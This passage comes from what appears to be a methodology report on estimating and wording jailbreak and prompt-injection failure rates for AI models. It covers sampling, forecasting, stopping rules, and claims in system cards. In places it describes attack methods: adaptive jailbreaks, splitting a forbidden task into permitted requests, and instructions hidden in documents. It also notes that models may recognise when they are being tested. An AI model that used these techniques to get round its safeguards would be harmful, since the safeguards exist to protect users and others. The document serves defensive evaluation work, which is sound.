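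A failure rate estimated for one wording of a request may not hold for another. The group had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

A related problem is to estimate how often random inputs lead a model to one particular output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes two approaches. One searches for inputs that produce the output and reweights them. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the probability from that, so it doesn't need to find such an input.

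In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared both approaches on models with one to four layers. The rare event was an input making a particular token the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities, measured earlier on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no input that caused the event and returned zero, which is dangerous in a safety test. The older activation method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

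Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. These results are for single tokens in tiny models, a very different setting from an agent that might make a harmful refund.

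### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A test of 1,000 requests is unlikely to include the one request in 100,000 that a model handles worst. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad that request would be from the riskiest requests in a small test. They first measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on one attempt. If Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

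−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

and fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities above 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 1%. Then a tenfold increase in n reduces −ln Q by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

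The group tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

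In these tests, the unwanted behaviour was producing one exact sentence, and the researchers could compute its probability without sampling replies. They also ran a more realistic version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 replies per request and looking for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts in this version correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. At 100 replies per request, even a test of 100 requests takes 10,000 trials, fifty times the company's budget.

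The forecasts assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and break this assumption.

### How success grows with repeated attempts

Success@K is hard to forecast for a large K because it depends on goals that attacks almost never achieve. If each attempt at a goal has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but only a 37% chance that 1,000 will. A tester who concludes after 100 failures that the goal can't be achieved will underestimate the risk.

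Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution. After n attempts at each goal, they forecast the result of N attempts with

1 − Success@N ≈ (1 − Success@n) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the results. If attacks break 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Across three attacks, two targets and two judges, forecasts from 100 attempts at each of 159 goals missed the true Success@1,000 by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Using each goal's observed success rate directly missed by 12.04 points.

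Many earlier studies fitted a straight line to the growth curve on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain that the points on such a curve aren't independent, because they come from the same samples, and that the line can forecast success rates above 100%. They also fit a beta distribution, but give more attempts to the goals with the fewest successes. This doesn't bias the fit, because it accounts for how many attempts each goal received. However, the method requires each attempt to be a fresh draw with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't suit attackers who revise their prompts after reading the replies.

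A beta distribution may not fit the success rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a test in which some goals broke on nearly every attempt and many never broke in 100. No single beta curve fitted both groups, so the study added a separate group of goals with no chance of success. The forecast then depends on how many of the unbroken goals are unbreakable, and 100 attempts aren't enough to tell.

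*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges the formula itself, because the formula treats α as constant. In tests on small open models, the share of unbroken goals fell faster and faster as attempts increased. On two models, a different curve, fitted to results from 100 variations of each request, predicted the share still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta curve was off by factors of 1.7 and 2.0. But the fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request, while the 10,000-variation test used one reply per variation. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but forecasting it this way took more replies than the test itself.

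The judge affects these forecasts too. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful, and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who checked the flags agreed with only 14% of the first judge's and 79% of the second's. A curve fitted to the first judge's verdicts would mostly forecast how its false alarms accumulate.

The company's budget is too small for most of this work. Feng and colleagues found that the average error rose only to 2.9 points when they used 40 goals, but making 100 attempts at each goal still takes 4,000 trials. With 200 trials, the company could make ten attempts at each of 20 goals and should forecast no further than a few dozen attempts, with wide error margins.

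### Where the weights come from

Testers of automated vehicles face the same problem, because crashes are rare in ordinary driving. In accelerated testing, they simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then weight the results. The weights come from a traffic model, which uses recordings of ordinary driving to estimate how often each situation occurs.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 lane changes, and the simulator makes half of all lane changes that close. Each close cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 40 of 200 simulated lane changes end in a crash, all after close cut-ins, the estimate is 40 × 0.0002 / 200, or four crashes per 100,000 lane changes. If the simulator produced close cut-ins only as often as they really occur, seeing 40 crashes would take about a million lane changes.

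That estimate also assumes that ordinary lane changes are almost perfectly safe, which 100 simulations without a failure cannot establish. Physics supports the assumption, because a car that cuts in far ahead leaves enough room to brake. The company has no comparable reason to assume that plain attacks on its assistant never work.

The traffic model is useful because most drivers aren't trying to make the automated car crash. But attackers choose whatever works, and they change their methods once they learn where the system is weak. If elaborate attacks grew from 10% of all attacks to 50%, the company's failure rate would rise from 2.45% to 10.25% without any change in the assistant. If all attacks were elaborate, the rate would be 20%.

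The company could use past attacks on the assistant to set its initial weights, but it can't tell from them what attackers will do next, and experts may reasonably disagree about that. The rate therefore holds only for the attacks the company declares, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues start from a threat model. Kaur likewise argues that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, as well as on the model itself. The company should publish its weights and each group's success rate and number of trials, so that anyone who expects a different mix of attacks can recalculate the overall rate.

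## Dividing the budget, stopping, and wording the coverage claim

The company wants to use its 200 trials to estimate a failure rate, check whether it left any combination of features untried, and find out how bad the worst attack is. No single way of choosing attacks is enough for all three, so the company can divide the budget among several methods.

### Splitting 200 trials three ways

One workable split gives 60 trials to a random sample, 120 to a designed set and 20 to a search:

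1. Before the first trial, write down the threat model, the population of attacks, the judge's rubric, the split and the rule for stopping.
2. Have a program draw 60 attacks at random from the grid, and run each one once. Only these trials support a rate.
3. Run a covering array of 120 rows, which supports a statement about the combinations tried.
4. Spend the last 20 trials on a search for the worst case, starting from whichever earlier attacks came closest to succeeding.

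If none of the 60 random attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the average success rate is 4.9%. It would have been 1.5% with 200 random attacks, so using attacks for the other two parts more than triples the limit. A company that has to show a rate below 2% needs at least 149 random attacks, all unsuccessful, which leaves too few for the array.

The 120 designed trials can cover every pair of feature values only if an array of the minimum size exists and the company's tool finds it. If the tool's smallest array has 130 rows, the company can take ten trials from the random sample to run the extra rows, which raises the limit to 5.8%, or it can run 120 of the rows and report the share of pairs they cover.

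Random trials can count towards both the upper limit and pair coverage, while array rows count only towards coverage. Sixty random attacks cover about 47 of the 120 pairs of technique and harm category. If the tool can build an array around existing tests, it may need as few as 73 more rows, which would leave up to 47 more trials for the search.

If a search of 20 queries fails, that is only weak evidence that the assistant is acceptable. Many of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues took more than 20 queries, and an adaptive campaign counts as only one trial. Suppose a search this short would break 30% of unsafe assistants and 5% of acceptable ones. If it failed, the chance that the assistant is unsafe would fall from 50% to 42%. If the search succeeds, the company has proof of a fault, so it should reserve about five of the 20 queries for rerunning the successful attack.

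*CART* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming system, gives evidence that putting the search last helps to find failures. The system starts with broad coverage, follows weaknesses as they appear, and varies later attacks so that they don't become rewordings of one another. On every target where the study could compare the two, the system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of starting attacks did.

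### When to stop

The upper limits above hold because the company fixed the number of trials in advance. A run of 59 failed attacks is the shortest that brings the limit below 5%. Suppose a tester instead keeps drawing attacks until 59 in a row fail, and dismisses any earlier successes as glitches. An assistant against which 5% of attacks succeed would pass this test within 200 trials 36% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

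Stopping at the first success settles whether a failure exists but gives an inflated rate. A tester who wants a rate can wait for several successes. If the r-th success comes on trial n of a random sample, an unbiased estimate is

(r − 1) / (n − 1).

If the third success comes on trial 41, the formula gives 2/40, or 5%, while dividing successes by trials gives 3/41, or 7.3%. With r = 1, the formula gives zero unless the first trial succeeds, so it can't usefully estimate the success rate when a test stops at one success.

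A tester can also stop when the Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability falls below some threshold. This estimate depends on the number of behaviours seen exactly once, which goes up and down by chance. Because the rule ends the test when that number is low, the final estimate tends to be too low. A fresh random batch, drawn after the main test stops, gives a fairer estimate.

Budget limits distort results mainly when they apply to each trial. If 10% of attacks would eventually work but half of those need more messages than the limit allows, the tester will measure 5%. A limit on total spending distorts results less, provided the tester reports any trial that the limit cut short. Dropping unfinished trials would bias the measured success rate if successful attacks take longer than failed ones.

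*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine experiments on ordinary tasks, it ended the test when the 97% interval around the score was narrower than 5 percentage points, or when more data had stopped narrowing it. This would have cut 57–97% of about 2,000 planned trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. The plans repeated every item ten times, so they had more trials to cut than a plan that runs each attack once.

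The rule needs randomly ordered trials, so it suits the random sample and not the search. It is also deliberately slow to stop when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. Under a simpler statistical model than the tool uses, a series with no successes would meet the ordinary 5-point rule after 81 trials and the stricter one after 416, so a 200-trial test with no successes would not stop early under the stricter rule.

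### Three rules that save money on agents

Other rules determine which attacks to skip. The Tencent tool that Yang and colleagues describe sends messages to deployed agents to test for leaked data, misused tools, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and access to things the user has no right to see. Three rules limit the number of messages, and each affects the results.

Under the first rule, the tester sends at most one light probe for faults that need a capability the agent appears to lack, such as a tool for reading files. Suppose the company planned 50 of its 200 trials for tool misuse, but its assistant has no tools, and ten of the other 150 attacks succeed. Running all 200 trials gives a success rate of 5%, while skipping 49 of the tool-misuse trials gives 10/151, or 6.6%, for the same assistant with the same faults. The tester also learns about the agent's capabilities from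 conversation, so an agent that wrongly denies having a tool gets almost no testing in that area. The company should record the area as untested, not as passed.

Under the second rule, the tester escalates to stronger attacks only after a refusal. The later attacks then run only on the harder goals, which makes their measured success rates too low, as happens in an ordered library that stops at the first success.

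The third rule ends the search for a type of fault after one confirmed instance. An agent that leaks its hidden instructions in one conversation out of 50 and an agent that always leaks them can both have a single finding. They would differ in the number of messages sent before that finding, so the company should log that number for each type of fault.

Some findings don't depend on a judge's opinion. In one test, the agent fails only if its reply contains a secret token from a page it should never have opened, and a program can check for that token. Evidence of unauthorised access is weaker because the judge has to know who may see what. Yang and colleagues treat jailbreaks of the underlying model as a separate, statistical question and test them with a large library of attacks. A company that runs both kinds of test should report the list of faults separately from the jailbreak rate.

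### What each strategy can support

The table assumes that someone has checked the judge's verdicts. The third column shows how the result usually misleads people about the system's robustness.

| Strategy | What it estimates | Usual bias | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Average success over a declared population | None for that population | An upper limit on the rate, with a confidence level |
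| Weighted sample | The same, with more trials where failures are likely | None on average, but often too robust if a heavily weighted group has few trials | An estimated rate with an interval |
| Published table | Success of known attacks | Too robust against new attacks, too weak if read as ordinary use | Results on this list, and comparisons between versions |
| Covering array | Whether small combinations of listed features cause failures | Too robust, because larger combinations and unlisted features go untested | The test included every pair at least once |
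| Fuzzing | Failures reachable from the starting attacks | Too weak if successes are read as a rate, too robust if the starting attacks were poor | These failures exist |
| Ordered library | Success@K for an attacker who learns | Too weak if read as an average, too robust for attacks dropped early | K attempts from this library broke this share of goals |
| Search | A lower bound on the worst case | Too robust if the search fails | This attack works at this rate on fresh runs |
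| Archive | The variety of successful attacks | Too robust with few trials per cell | These different kinds of failure exist |
| Trained attacker | Success of one attacker's prompts | Too robust if training was poor, too weak if read as ordinary attacks | This attacker, after this much training, succeeds at this rate |

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) shows how much results can differ between rows. It tested 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. The two models almost completely resisted attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way. Most successes came from attacks that revised their attempts, so a tester using only fixed disguises would have found almost none of the successes.

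### Writing the claim

Readers often see a claim without the report that supports it, so the claim should include the denominator, threat model, selection rule, judge and date. The examples below are ordered from weak to strong. The split test supports the first three if no attack succeeds, and the last two need more trials.

1. "On 4 December 2026, one tester with an ordinary customer account tried to make version 3.2 issue an unauthorised refund. The tester sent 20 messages, choosing each after reading the last reply. The payment log shows no refund."
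2. "On 2 and 3 December 2026, we ran 120 attacks on version 3.2 that an outsider with an ordinary account could carry out. Every pair of values from our six listed features appeared at least once. Two people read each reply and found none harmful."
3. "On 1 December 2026, we drew 60 attacks on version 3.2 at random from 69,120 equally weighted combinations open to an outsider with an ordinary account. Two people read each reply and found none harmful. With 95% confidence, the average success rate over those combinations is below 4.9%."
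4. "In December 2026, we drew 299 attacks on version 3.2 at random, weighted to match the attacks that outsiders with ordinary accounts had sent us that year. Two people read each reply and found none harmful. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of attacks from that mixture succeed."
5. "In December 2026, three separate teams with ordinary accounts each spent 500 messages trying to obtain another customer's data from version 3.2, adapting to its replies. With the same method, teams had found a planted weakness in nine of ten practice campaigns. The access log shows that none obtained the data."

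Claim 4 is the strongest claim about the average attack, and claim 5 is the strongest about a determined attacker. The practice campaigns in claim 5 are its positive control.

Two common overclaims can be repaired in the same way:

| Overclaim | Supported version |
|---|---|
| "Our red teaming covers all attack categories." | "On 2 and 3 December 2026, we ran 120 attacks that an outsider with an ordinary account could carry out. They paired each of our 10 harm categories with each of our 12 techniques. Two people judged the replies. Our list has no attacks that plant instructions for a later conversation." |
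| "We have fixed every vulnerability our red team found." | "On 4 December 2026, we reran the 14 attacks that had broken version 3.1 from an ordinary account, ten times each, on version 3.2. Two people judged all 140 replies harmless. We have not repeated the search that found the 14." |

Published sentences often fall between the two columns. OpenAI wrote that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence gives a rate and a comparison, but a reader would also need to know how many requests there were, how OpenAI chose them and who judged the replies.

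### When the attack space grows

A claim about all attacks can fail even if the company keeps testing and repairing. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when that process leaves no attack open. They assume that each open attack has at least a chance ε of discovery in every round, that the developer repairs whatever it discovers, and that later updates preserve the repairs. For a fixed set of N open attacks, the chance that any remains after t rounds is at most

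N × (1 − ε)^t,

which falls towards zero.

How long this takes depends on how much each repair blocks. Suppose again that one technique works in two languages, which makes 1,440 cells vulnerable, and that each round tests one random cell of the grid. If each repair blocks only the attack found, then by the formula about 710,000 rounds are enough for at least a 95% chance of finishing. If each repair blocks the technique throughout a language, the company needs only two repairs, and 353 rounds are enough for the same chance.

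Testing also has to continue. If the company loses interest in an attack, so that the chance of discovering it is 1/4 in round 2, 1/9 in round 3 and 1/t² in round t, there is a 50% chance that nobody ever finds it. If the chance is 1/t instead, someone is certain to find it eventually.

A longer conversation limit or a new tool makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, the developer still closes each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when no attack is open. Suppose that by month t, the first t + 10 attacks on an endless list have become possible and the developer has closed the first t. Attack 50 is closed from month 50 onwards, but ten attacks are open in every month.

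"Covers all attack categories" fails this test because it has no date and no fixed list. The five model claims pass because each describes finished trials on one version of the assistant, but they don't extend to later versions. If the company lets its assistant read calendar invitations, for example, that adds a fifth input channel. The grid grows from 69,120 to 86,400 cells and gains 39 pairs, so the same 120 trials cover 95% of the pairs. The 4.9% limit still applies to the old cells, but if every attack through the calendar worked, the average success rate over the new grid could be as high as 24%.

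Further training can undo repairs, so the assumption that they last also needs checking. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests that the developer reruns after each change. These tests help only if someone runs them and acts on the results.

### Safety cases and system cards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The same framework suggests that records of red teaming and of the repairs that followed can support such arguments. OWASP's manual also stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

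Kaur also lists what a developer should publish, separately for each model and harm category, before using a clean result in a safety case. The list includes the unit of a trial, the number of trials and failures counted in that unit, the correlation between related prompts, and how often the method succeeds on systems known to be unsafe. If a harm is too rare for any feasible test to certify its absence, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none reported with the correlation.

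OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) meets several of these demands. It gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them written by an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. For attackers that adapt over several messages, it reports how often the model resists all n attempts. On 1,810 selected prompt injections, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a different set of injections, the model resisted 99.79% of individual queries.

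In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked the systems that OpenAI had planted as bait, but OpenAI warns in the model's card that this doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI also notes repeatedly that failure rates on deliberately hard cases don't describe ordinary use. Six days after publishing the card, it expanded its discussion of the limits of such results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts more weight on testing effort. One outside team spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, and another ran over 6,700 prompts. Under Kaur's rule for adaptive campaigns, the 6,500 requests count as a handful of trials at most, so they can't support the 0.05% upper limit that 6,500 clean random draws would give.

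The first team found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, and four of those led to an exploit with the help of a weaker model. The safeguards held if the threat model covers only finished exploits from Fable 5.1 alone, but failed if it includes attackers who use several models.

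The same card has a section on "safeguards coverage", the share of harmful examples that Anthropic's filters flag. Pair coverage describes the test, but this share describes the defence, as does OpenAI's phrase "improving coverage over universal jailbreaks". A filter can flag every example in a set that contains few kinds of attack, so a high share doesn't show how many kinds the developer tried.

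Anthropic's main conclusion is that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, roughly one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and adds a lot to what an attacker could already do. It also says it doesn't expect its filters to be perfectly robust. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the conclusion and describes a temporarily wider safety margin, so Anthropic doesn't treat the result as proof that no such jailbreak exists.

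Definitions like these matter when someone disputes the result. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 first launched, and that Anthropic denied it was real. When Anthropic made the model available again, it published a draft severity scale and a list of the harms its filters are and aren't meant to stop. Outsiders can use the list to check whether a claimed jailbreak involves a harm the filters are meant to stop.

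Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a safety case. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is limited. One claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so the report needs separate evidence that its list of threats is complete, which no success rate can supply. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

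METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how an outside evaluator can limit a claim. The tests measured the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its resistance to attack, but the wording would suit a red-team report. METR states the two claims it tried to assess, the five tasks it used for capability testing and its ten business days of access. It also says that it didn't check compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds or assess the model's alignment, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.
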